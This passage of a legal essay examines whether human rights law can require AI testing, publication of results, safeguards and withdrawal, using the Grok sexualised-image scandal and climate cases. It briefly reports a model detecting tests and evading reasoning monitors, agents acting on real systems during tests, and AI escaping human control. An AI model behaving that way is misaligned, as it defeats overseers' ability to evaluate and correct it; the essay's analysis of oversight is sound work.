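The comparison has a limit, though. A chemist can calculate how much carbon dioxide a barrel of oil will produce, wherever someone burns it, but a model's effect on job applicants depends on the recruiter's instructions and on whether a person checks the results. Tests could show that the model gives lower scores to applicants with Arabic surnames, but not how many of them would be rejected as a result.

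The right time for an assessment depends on the harm. The use of personal data should be assessed before training. To assess most other harms, the developer needs at least a working version of the model, so the last full assessment will usually come shortly before release. If the developer intends to publish the weights, an assessment after release is too late because nobody can recall them. If it keeps the model on its own computers, a government could argue, as Norway did, that there will still be time to act after release. That argument works only if some authority has the power to act, which British regulators mostly lack.

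Heri and Jamali's objection applies with more force to AI. Norwegian law restricts the commitments an oil company may make before final approval. An AI developer may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and promised the model to customers. If tests take place in the week before launch, few people at the company will welcome a delay. Harm can also begin before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when agents acted against real systems during test runs.

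One assessment will not be enough for a model that keeps changing. According to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*, Romania introduced new industrial permits after the disaster at Baia Mare. Companies must renew them every five or ten years, and officials can revise them if new effects appear. Five years is far too long to wait before reassessing an AI model, but a rule allowing officials to revise a permit when new effects appear would suit one well.

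### A human rights exam for models

Developers can already test for some effects on rights fairly directly. To check for discrimination, they can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They can also try to make the model repeat personal details from its training data, or ask doctors to check its medical advice. Freedom of expression is harder to test. Developers can easily count how many lawful questions a model refuses to answer, but people disagree about which refusals are justified. These tests mostly can't assess the right to a remedy, because it depends on whether a bank or employer lets people challenge a decision.

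*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reason about human rights law. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. The pilot covered only the right to water and used nine invented scenarios. In one, thousands of families in a poor settlement depend on a few communal taps that are often dry, while the government spends its money on large industrial projects.

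Each model had to identify the kind of failure, choose the legal rule that applied, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. The team asked each model every question five times in May 2026 and shuffled the possible answers. The percentages below show how often each model met the team's standard for a correct answer.

| Model | All questions | Choosing the rule | Ranking the rules | Proposing remedies |
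|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 57.7 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7 | 71.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.8 | 77.4 | 18.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33.9 | 49.4 | 2.5 | 53.1 |

The team included Qwen, a small model that anyone can download, for comparison. The three leading models were more accurate at choosing a rule than at identifying what had gone wrong. On one version of the question about what had gone wrong, they were right only 47% to 54% of the time. This worried the team because a lawyer who misidentifies the problem is likely to propose the wrong remedy.

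Thais and colleagues call the results exploratory. Human rights specialists reviewed the material, but so many dropped out that three of the nine scenarios received no ratings. The ranking task had a strict pass mark and, the team concedes, tested little more than memory of the rules. A program graded the remedies by measuring how closely each model's answer resembled a reference answer. The team set the program's pass mark using 40 answers that two people had rated, but the raters' agreement on which answers were good enough was only 0.02, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Qwen's respectable result on remedies may therefore reflect the grading more than the model's ability.

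The team designed this benchmark for a different purpose, and even a much larger version would not show that a model respects anyone's rights. A model might answer every question about the right to water correctly and still reveal a patient's illness to a stranger, while a model that cannot answer questions about treaty law might treat every job applicant fairly.

Tests of a model's behaviour are more relevant, but they produce averages, and rights belong to individuals. Suppose a model reveals private information in one conversation out of 100,000. If people have ten million conversations with it every day, it will do so about a hundred times a day. Whether that rate is lawful depends on how serious the disclosures are and what the developer could have done about them, and the test score doesn't measure either.

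The evidence is weaker still if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This problem hardly justifies skipping the tests, but a developer assessing its model in good faith would have to report it and trust good results less. The developer could also make its tests more realistic, or compare the results with those of a small trial with real customers.

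### Six visitors at Anthropic

In the Norwegian system, the oil company itself prepares the final assessment, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the law requires up-to-date and sufficient information. So human rights law does not clearly entitle anyone to an independent test. Some AI developers have nevertheless begun to let outsiders test their systems.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes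 independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The precaution may have been sensible, but readers had to take METR's word for part of its conclusion.

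The White House has set a timetable for broader safety measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that these dates implement voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

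These arrangements could help a claimant in Europe, who must show that the State had some reasonable measure available. A government can hardly argue that outside testing is impossible or ruinously expensive when two leading developers already allow it. The claimant could ask why the State did not at least require the same access for its own experts.

However, these arrangements are better evidence that outside testers can get access than that testing protects human rights. METR's report on Anthropic concerned how fast AI is speeding up AI research, not harms such as discrimination in hiring. Testing that Anthropic can afford may also be an unreasonable demand on a company with thirty employees. A government might also argue that voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary. Norway did benefit from a promise about future assessments, but its government made that promise and also had the power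 to refuse a project. A developer can abandon its own promise when a competitor releases a better model, and a State that relied on that promise would then have nothing else to show a court.

### Testing, publishing and holding back a model

The environmental cases support a duty to test much more strongly than a duty to keep a model off the market. In all four, the Court said the State must have proper studies before it decides. If judges extended the rule to AI, a State could probably satisfy it by requiring developers to run suitable tests and checking that they did.

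A duty to publish also has good support. Romania was at fault partly because it held public meetings without showing anyone the study. A developer that publishes its test results on the day of release does something similar, because by then the public can no longer influence the decision. However, the Court has required access to the conclusions of studies, not to every page. A developer could reasonably withhold the exact questions that led its model to explain how to make a poison, as long as it disclosed that the model could do so.

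A duty not to release a model after a bad test result would need a different legal basis. In the Romanian case, the judges said it was not their role to replace the authorities' view of the best environmental and industrial policy with their own. Even the dissenting judges in Oslo, who wanted the climate study done earlier, accepted that Norway could complete the study and still open the area. Under this approach, a government that reads a report about biased scores, consults the public and lets the developer go ahead may have met its duty to assess the risk.

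A State may still have violated its separate duty to protect life, as Turkey did at Ümraniye, if the test revealed a real and immediate danger and the State failed to act on it. If a model recommends lethal doses of medicine, the only effective step may be to stop its release until the developer corrects it. If the model gives unfair scores to job applicants, the State has more choice. It might allow the release but forbid recruiters to use the model until a new test shows the bias is gone.

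## Could human rights law govern release, safeguards and withdrawal?

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. They typed a request under a woman's picture, and Grok posted the altered image as a public reply. xAI also owned X, so the same company had trained the model, chosen its safeguards and put it on the network where the images spread. It could blame the users for what happened, but not a separate deployer.

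### Three counts of the images

xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website since August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European research group. On X, requests to undress people increased during December. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. The next day X introduced a tool for altering real photographs, Newswav reported, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the following nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

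AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people were women. Across the whole sample, 2% of images showed people who appeared to be minors, based on a Google AI model's assessment of their ages. Not all of them were scantily dressed.

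In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to sort 525,000 Grok images from the first week of January, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of 23,000.

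The Center's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. None of these figures separates people who had agreed to the picture from people who had not. The figure of 23,000 is based on only 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number about a fifth higher or lower. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as a minimum and calls all these images child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was broader than many legal definitions. Even the lowest estimate is very large. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

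### What X changed and how governments responded

Musk responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January X limited the image tool to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics collected showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. But Conger and colleagues pointed out that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still there.

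Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after X gave assurances about its safeguards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images.

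The European Commission told X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. There was still no result when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

The EU was slower to enforce its ban on AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes than to pass it. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), and it took effect on 2 December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs a day later.

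### What did the authorities know, and what could they have done?

Suppose a nurse in Leeds discovers on 4 January that a stranger has used Grok to create an image of her in transparent underwear. She later accuses the United Kingdom of failing to protect her private life.

If she complains about how officials behaved that week, she will probably lose, because few judges would call their response negligent. French authorities had opened an investigation only two days earlier, AI Forensics published the first large study on 5 January, and Ofcom acted a week after that.

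The nurse has a better complaint about the years before. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that developers have offered apps that undress women in photos since about 2019, so the danger was well known even if Grok's part in it was new. In 2025 the British Parliament made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, about a month after the nurse found her picture. In *K.U. v. Finland*, a law that came into force after the harm did not help the government.

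She must also identify a measure that had a real prospect of reducing the harm. She can point to X's own changes, which coincided with a steep fall in revealing images within about two weeks and left the chatbot running. A regulator with the power to order those changes at the start of January could have spared many women. Filters and refusals were already standard on other companies' image generators, which would weaken any government argument that nobody knew in advance whether such an order would work.

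### Would it have been enough to punish the users?

Musk's statement implied that the law should deal with the people who typed the requests. In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered what a State owes someone who can name her online abuser. Valeriya Volodina's violent former partner had published intimate photographs of her on fake social media profiles, one of which had her son's classmates and teacher as contacts. She also reported death threats and a tracking device in her bag. The police took almost two years to open a criminal case, then closed it because the time limit for prosecution had passed.

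The Court found a violation of Article 8. It said that online abuse is closely linked to offline violence, and that a civil claim would not have deterred conduct this serious. Russian law gave the police the powers they needed, but they used them too slowly.

The judgment supports the nurse if the British police ignore her complaint. It is less useful against xAI, because the Court did not address the duties of the companies that ran the social networks and accepted a legal framework aimed at the abuser. A government that actively prosecutes users could cite the Court's acceptance of that framework in its defence.

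However, Volodina had one persecutor, whereas the women on X had many strangers targeting them. If one in a thousand of the 1.8 million images posted over nine days had led to a complaint, the police would have had 1,800 investigations, many involving anonymous users abroad. AI Forensics also found that simple requests worked, so users did not have to trick the system. Under those conditions, a criminal ban gives a woman very little protection before the picture appears, and the Court has long insisted that rights must be practical and effective. The nurse could reasonably argue that some authority needed the power to make X stop. She would find it harder to persuade the judges that human rights law prescribes which safeguards xAI should have built.

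### What a State may impose and what it must

A State can face complaints from developers that it has regulated them too strictly and from victims that it has regulated too little. The European Court of Human Rights leaves governments room to choose between too much regulation and too little. When it upholds a strict law, it decides that the State was allowed to pass it, so other States can still choose a milder one.

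In 2006 the Estonian news site Delfi published an article about a ferry company whose ships had broken up ice roads to the islands. Readers posted threats and insults against the company's main shareholder. His lawyers complained six weeks later, and Delfi removed about twenty comments the same day, but the Estonian courts still ordered it to pay him about €320. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Delfi's freedom of expression. The court noted that Delfi was a professional, commercial site that invited comments, that the commenters were hard to trace, and that the worst comments were plainly unlawful. It added that the case did not concern discussion forums or social networks whose owners publish no content of their own.

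Two years later, in *Pihl v. Sweden*, a man complained that Sweden had refused to hold a small non-profit association liable for an anonymous comment on its blog that called him a drug user. The association had deleted the comment and apologised the day after he objected. The Court rejected his complaint. It had therefore allowed both Estonia's decision to make a website pay and Sweden's decision not to.

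A State would have a stronger case for making xAI liable for Grok's images than Estonia had for making Delfi liable for its readers' comments, because xAI's model produced the images and its account posted them. Whether a State *must* make the developer liable is less clear. *Pihl* concerned a single insult on a small blog, so it offers little guidance on sexual images of children on a network with hundreds of millions of users. The State is more likely to be obliged to act against the company the more serious the harm is and the weaker the alternatives are.

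The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shows what a legislature can impose. It amends the AI Act to ban companies from marketing systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse. Users break the ban only if they generate such material on purpose. The possible safeguards the legislators mention are cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on complaints.

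They also explain why they think the ban respects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. It covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent, and requires adequate rather than perfect safeguards for general systems. This defence is persuasive, but a ban this narrow does not cover partially nude pictures that leave intimate parts covered, so it would not apply to many of the bikini images that caused the outrage. AI Forensics had warned against such a narrow definition in January, giving the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The nurse's transparent underwear probably falls within the ban. A colleague whom Grok put in an ordinary swimsuit would have to rely on national law about privacy or the use of her image.

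### Checks before publication

The EU's Court of Justice decided *Russmedia* on 2 December 2025, less than a month before the flood of images. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner took it down within an hour of hearing from her, but other websites had already copied the advertisement.

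The Court held that the owner shared responsibility under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement, partly because its terms allowed it to copy, change and distribute advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, the owner had to check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse publication unless the person described had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take security measures against copying. The EU rules that protect websites from liability for their users' content did not exempt it from these duties.

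Much of this reasoning fits Grok. AI Forensics notes that xAI's terms make users responsible for what the chatbot produces while claiming broad rights over their data. xAI also did more than the Romanian site, because its software made the image and could have checked the photograph and the request before posting. A judge could reasonably question whether creating an image should carry a lighter duty than displaying it.

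The argument is weaker for material other than sexual pictures of real people. *Russmedia* concerned sensitive data in a public advertisement, and it is debatable whether a picture of someone in a bikini reveals anything about their sex life. A chatbot that answers a private question about a named politician's health may also handle sensitive data, but its developer could hardly get the politician's consent before every answer. The ruling therefore extends fairly well to Grok's public photo editor but poorly to general conversation.

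The ruling also makes anonymous posting difficult, because a website has to identify advertisers to check that they are the people in the photographs. Developers of image tools can avoid this problem in most cases by blocking requests to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph.

### A safety team of two or three

The team responsible for preventing serious harm from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in press reports that Vergnolle cites. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. None of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

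If a State had required people to approve each image before Grok posted it, X would have needed about 170 reviewers every day. Grok posted about 490,000 images a day, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each could check 2,880 in eight hours. A large company could afford that many reviewers, and could manage with far fewer if software first picked out edited photographs of real people. But the reviewers would spend their days looking at abuse, as the data workers in Nairobi did, and reviewing private requests in the same way would intrude on every user's privacy.

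Human oversight is more useful when someone at the company watches the overall pattern and has the authority to intervene. A public apology for an image of young girls had appeared by 28 December, and a person with that authority could have postponed the new photo tool, which appeared the next day. A law can require a company to appoint such a person, record warnings and explain how it responded, without setting the number of reviewers it employs.

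Oversight of decisions about individuals is different, because deployers mostly carry it out. If a recruiter uses a model to reject applicants, the recruiter's staff must check the result. The developer can only make checking possible, by explaining the model's limits and letting people override it. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, but this achieves little if the person intervening approves every score in five seconds. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on human oversight, along with other rules for high-risk systems.

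### Weights that nobody can recall

If xAI had published the weights of Grok's image generator, anyone could have kept using the January version. In 2022 the British company Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for a new version of its Stable Diffusion model, but people who preferred the earlier version could keep using their copies.

The EU ban takes some account of this. A developer must correct the misuse it observes, but only through measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released, so a developer that has published weights need not do the impossible. But it must have had adequate safeguards at the start, and the ban covers systems that make the forbidden images "without requiring significant technical modification". A filter that users can delete by changing one line of code would hardly count as a safeguard. It is much less clear whether an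 hour of extra training on a home computer is a significant modification, which matters a great deal for open models.

Before it became law, the ban drew a warning from AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, that it could go too far in restricting open-source AI. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. It found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or had some association with sexualised deepfakes, and that most of the harm was on small sites, often based abroad. Those sites will not comply voluntarily, which is a good reason to look further up the supply chain, but published models may not all contribute to them equally.

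Human rights law would permit a State to demand more care before an open release than before a hosted one, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its chance to correct mistakes. A total ban on publishing weights would be much harder to justify. Researchers use open models to find faults that companies miss, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company. A victim who argued that the State was obliged to prevent an open release would need evidence that the particular model made a serious harm easy, that the developer or the authorities knew this beforehand, and that similar models were not already freely available. If they were, stopping the release might not have changed anything.

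### Switching off a feature

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok, including its ordinary uses. In Europe, that would need a strong justification. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites to stop people from reading one page. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the rights of a student who could no longer reach his own site there. A State should therefore try to disable the photo editor first. It could justify a wider block if the company refused to cooperate or the harm moved to another part of the service, as happened when Grok's website remained open.

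A State that knows of continuing serious harm, has a narrow measure available and does nothing would have a poor defence, as Turkey did over the rubbish tip at Ümraniye. Someone harmed by Grok's website in June could ask what her government had done since January. X is entitled to a fair procedure before it pays a fine, but a continuing investigation becomes a less convincing answer each month.

Images can stay online after the tool that made them is withdrawn. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X on 15 January, and that some pictures remained accessible by direct link after X had removed the post. Shultz and colleagues say that new American and British rules require platforms to take down such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.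 The nurse might care more about that deadline than about changes to xAI's model, but a legislator who wants to protect her needs rules for both the removal of images and the model itself.

### What would human rights add to the suits over ChatGPT?

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

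These suits rest on consumer and product law, which has advantages over a human rights claim. The defendant is the company itself, and a court can order it to pay or to change its product. The attorneys general need not show that any government failed in its duty. For a deception claim, they can focus on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew.

Consumer law is less suited to the nurse's case, because she may never have used Grok or relied on anything xAI said about it. Product law can protect bystanders, but usually only against certain kinds of damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological injury, but not a loss of privacy or discrimination alone. If the nurse is humiliated but does not become ill, she has no claim under the directive, whereas the right to private life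 protects her dignity and her control over her image.

A victim can also use a human rights claim to challenge official inaction. An American attorney general may decide not to sue, or may settle for a small sum, and a victim usually cannot force a different decision. In Europe, the nurse could argue that the government violated her rights by leaving her without any effective protection. If she won, she might receive modest compensation from the State, and the government would have to fix the gap in the law.

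## Does the State's duty cover catastrophic risks that have never occurred?

The nurse in Leeds could show a court the picture Grok made of her. Some specialists fear that AI systems could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity, a far larger harm that has never happened. Human rights courts usually look back at an injury and ask what the State should have done. After human extinction there would be no court and no claimant, so any duty to prevent it would have to apply beforehand.

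### The argument for a duty to regulate

Druzin and two other law professors in Hong Kong argue that this duty already exists. They rely on the right to life, which obliges States to protect people against foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and on the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under the principle's best-known wording, which governments agreed on in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible.

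The article also argues that AI may be a threat of this kind. Developers might fail to give a very capable system the goals they intended, and might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. People might recover from either failure alone, but the harm from both together could be permanent. The article accepts that specialists disagree about whether the danger exists, but concludes that States must regulate AI development now because nobody can rule the danger out and the loss would be total.

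On this view, the State's duty applies even if a machine would do the killing, because the duty also covers harm that nobody intends. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia should have protected a town from mudslides.

Druzin and colleagues invite others to work out what the regulation should contain. They come closest to specifying it themselves when they suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe, and that States should keep AI products off the market until their potential harmful effects are "fully understood". Nobody fully understands any general-purpose model, so taken literally, this standard would stop every release. A claimant would need to name a narrower measure, because a court will ask which reasonable measure the State failed to take.

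### Foreseeable threats and the Torres Strait

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, explains the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and supports the starting point of the argument well. States must take reasonable measures that are not disproportionately burdensome against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life from private persons and companies. A State can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee also tells States to prepare, where necessary, for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

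But it does not define "reasonably foreseeable", and it recommends the precautionary approach only in a paragraph on the environment. The UN Human Rights Committee added a reference to climate change caused by private actors while drafting that paragraph, so it was thinking of companies as well as governments. But the Committee did not extend precaution to every threat to life, which Druzin and colleagues would do.

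The UN Human Rights Committee comes closest to addressing AI in a passage on autonomous weapons. The Committee says that States should not develop weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless someone has established that their use would respect the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, much as the article proposes for AI in general. But weapons are made to kill or injure, so the passage is hard to extend to a model used mostly to write emails and computer code.

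In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered a danger that lay partly in the future. Daniel Billy and other Indigenous people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, north of Australia, complained that the government had done too little about climate change. A flood had destroyed one man's home in 2010, and salt water had ruined families' food gardens. The islanders said their homes would become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Australia replied that the right-to-life claim rested on speculation about harm that had not occurred, according to ESCR-Net's *Daniel Billy et al. vs. Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*.

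The UN Human Rights Committee agreed to consider the complaint because the risk to the islanders was "more than a theoretical possibility". It accepted that climate change can threaten the right to life, but found no violation of that right because the islanders had not shown a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger or extreme hardship, and 10 to 15 years was enough time for Australia to finish its sea walls and move people if necessary. The Committee did find that Australia had violated their rights to private life, family and home, and to their culture, because it had not explained the delay in building the walls.

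Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that the Committee will consider threats to life 10 to 15 years away. They are right but leave out that the claim about the right to life failed. The omission matters because a government accused of neglecting AI could use the Committee's reasoning to argue that it, too, still had time to act. The islanders' evidence, which included flooded villages and a government agency's report on the danger, was also much better than any that exists about an AI catastrophe.

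Five members of the UN Human Rights Committee would have found a violation of the right to life. Three of them, Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin, objected that the majority had borrowed too strict a standard from refugee cases. They wrote that the Committee's case law "promises far more than the majority delivers". Quist and Krafcik's critique, *'Promising More than It Delivers'?*, takes its title from that complaint.

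A claimant in an AI case could answer the point about time by contrasting AI with rising seas. The sea rises gradually, so a government that builds a wall late may still save the next village, but people who lost control of a very capable AI system might have no later chance to regain it. This is a good answer if the loss would be sudden and permanent, but specialists disagree about whether it would be.

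### Is precaution a rule of international law?

Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law, though their footnotes show how contested that is. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between them, but did not therefore shift the burden of proof. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law.

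A claimant may not need to show that precaution is a free-standing rule. The same judges of the law of the sea tribunal said that a State fails to exercise due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". The right to life already requires due diligence, so precaution can help a court decide how careful a State should have been.

Many of the legal authorities also permit precaution without requiring it. Trade rulings on asbestos and on hormones in beef let governments rely on a respected minority of scientists when they restrict a product. A government that restricted AI could cite those rulings in its defence, but they would be of little use to a citizen trying to force a reluctant government to act.

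The article says that the Strasbourg court has required protection against dangerous activities whose threat to life "had yet to materialize", citing a rubbish tip and a reservoir. But methane at the tip in Ümraniye had already exploded, and water from the reservoir had flooded homes in Vladivostok, so the judges did not have to decide whether a State must guard against something unprecedented. The Court did refer to precaution in *Tătar v. Romania*, a gold mining case, but the violation it found was of the right to private life, not the right to life.

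### Burning waste near Naples

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) supports the argument better than those older cases. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and residents had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste around Naples and Caserta, in an area of about 2.9 million people. Officials had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1996 a parliamentary commission cited a report that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. The next year a former member of one of the criminal groups told Parliament how the illegal waste business worked, and the State kept his statements secret until 2013.

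The Court did not require proof of a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness, although Italy argued that nobody had proved one. The applicants had lived for years among pollution they could not avoid, and this was enough to make the risk to their lives real and imminent. Uncertainty about the precise effects on each person did not remove the State's duty, because investigating was one of the most important parts of that duty and a State could otherwise rely on its own failure to study a danger.

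The Court found that Italy had violated the right to life because its response to environmental pollution was slow and badly coordinated. According to *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note by the barristers' group FTB Chambers, the Court had never before found a violation of this right in an environmental pollution case.

This reasoning would help a claimant whose government had never examined the most capable models. The government could not easily claim that it knew of no danger if it had chosen not to look. The claimant might argue that the government should have required developers to report serious incidents, or empowered its own experts to test models. Those measures would be proportionate even if the danger later turned out to be small. An order to stop all development would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

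But the uncertainty near Naples was about who had fallen ill because of dioxins and heavy metals. Italy did not seriously dispute that these substances can kill people. The European Court of Human Rights also said that a risk must be "sufficiently ascertainable" and close to the person in both place and time. Residents near Naples could smell the smoke, whereas a person who fears a future AI system is no closer to it than anyone else and cannot say when it will exist.

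### A danger that everyone shares

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court considered a danger to everyone. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older people. Switzerland produces a tiny share of the world's emissions, so even a perfect national policy would not have noticeably cooled Swiss summers.

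The Court held that each State is responsible for its own share of the problem and cannot avoid it by pointing to other States. The claimants did not have to prove that better Swiss policies would have prevented the harm. The Court found a violation of Article 8, on private and family life, and did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

A government with a leading AI developer on its territory often says that if it imposes limits, a rival country will build the same system anyway. *KlimaSeniorinnen* weakens that excuse but does not remove it completely. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that Switzerland avoids reduces the total a little, whereas delaying one AI developer might achieve nothing if another finished the same system a month later, or might even put a less careful company in the lead. The government would still have to show that either outcome was likely.

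The four women could not bring the case in their own names because they did not meet the Court's test for individuals, which requires high-intensity exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. The Court let the association bring the case because it was lawfully established, existed to defend people against climate change and genuinely represented those affected. Human extinction would threaten everyone equally, so an individual applicant would face the same difficulty as the four women, and an association would seem the natural claimant.

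In *Cannavacciuolo*, however, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let environmental associations use that route, because the rule in *KlimaSeniorinnen* is limited to climate change. The Court found no other "special considerations" that might justify an exception. An association concerned about AI could reasonably argue that a danger to all future generations is such a consideration, since that danger was part of the reason for the climate rule. But the Court has shown little willingness to extend the exception.

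In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice reinforced the State's duty to control private companies. It said that a State may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence by not passing the laws needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. As under the human rights treaties, the State is responsible only for its own failure. The opinion is not binding, but the judges adopted it unanimously, and national courts will find it hard to ignore.

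### The disagreement about AI

The International Court of Justice could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated as the best available science. Hundreds of scientists write those reports from thousands of studies, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Scientists can measure how much carbon dioxide people have emitted and how far temperatures have risen. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first edition, in 2025, reported that experts disagreed greatly about how likely people were to lose control of AI.

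Druzin and colleagues distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers they accept as possible but cannot put a probability on, and dangers whose existence they dispute, and place extinction by AI in the last group. No human rights court has yet found a State at fault for neglecting a disputed danger, which is the weakest point in their argument. Judges in an AI case would first have to decide whether the danger was real, whereas in the climate and pollution cases they had to decide how much a State should do about an accepted danger.

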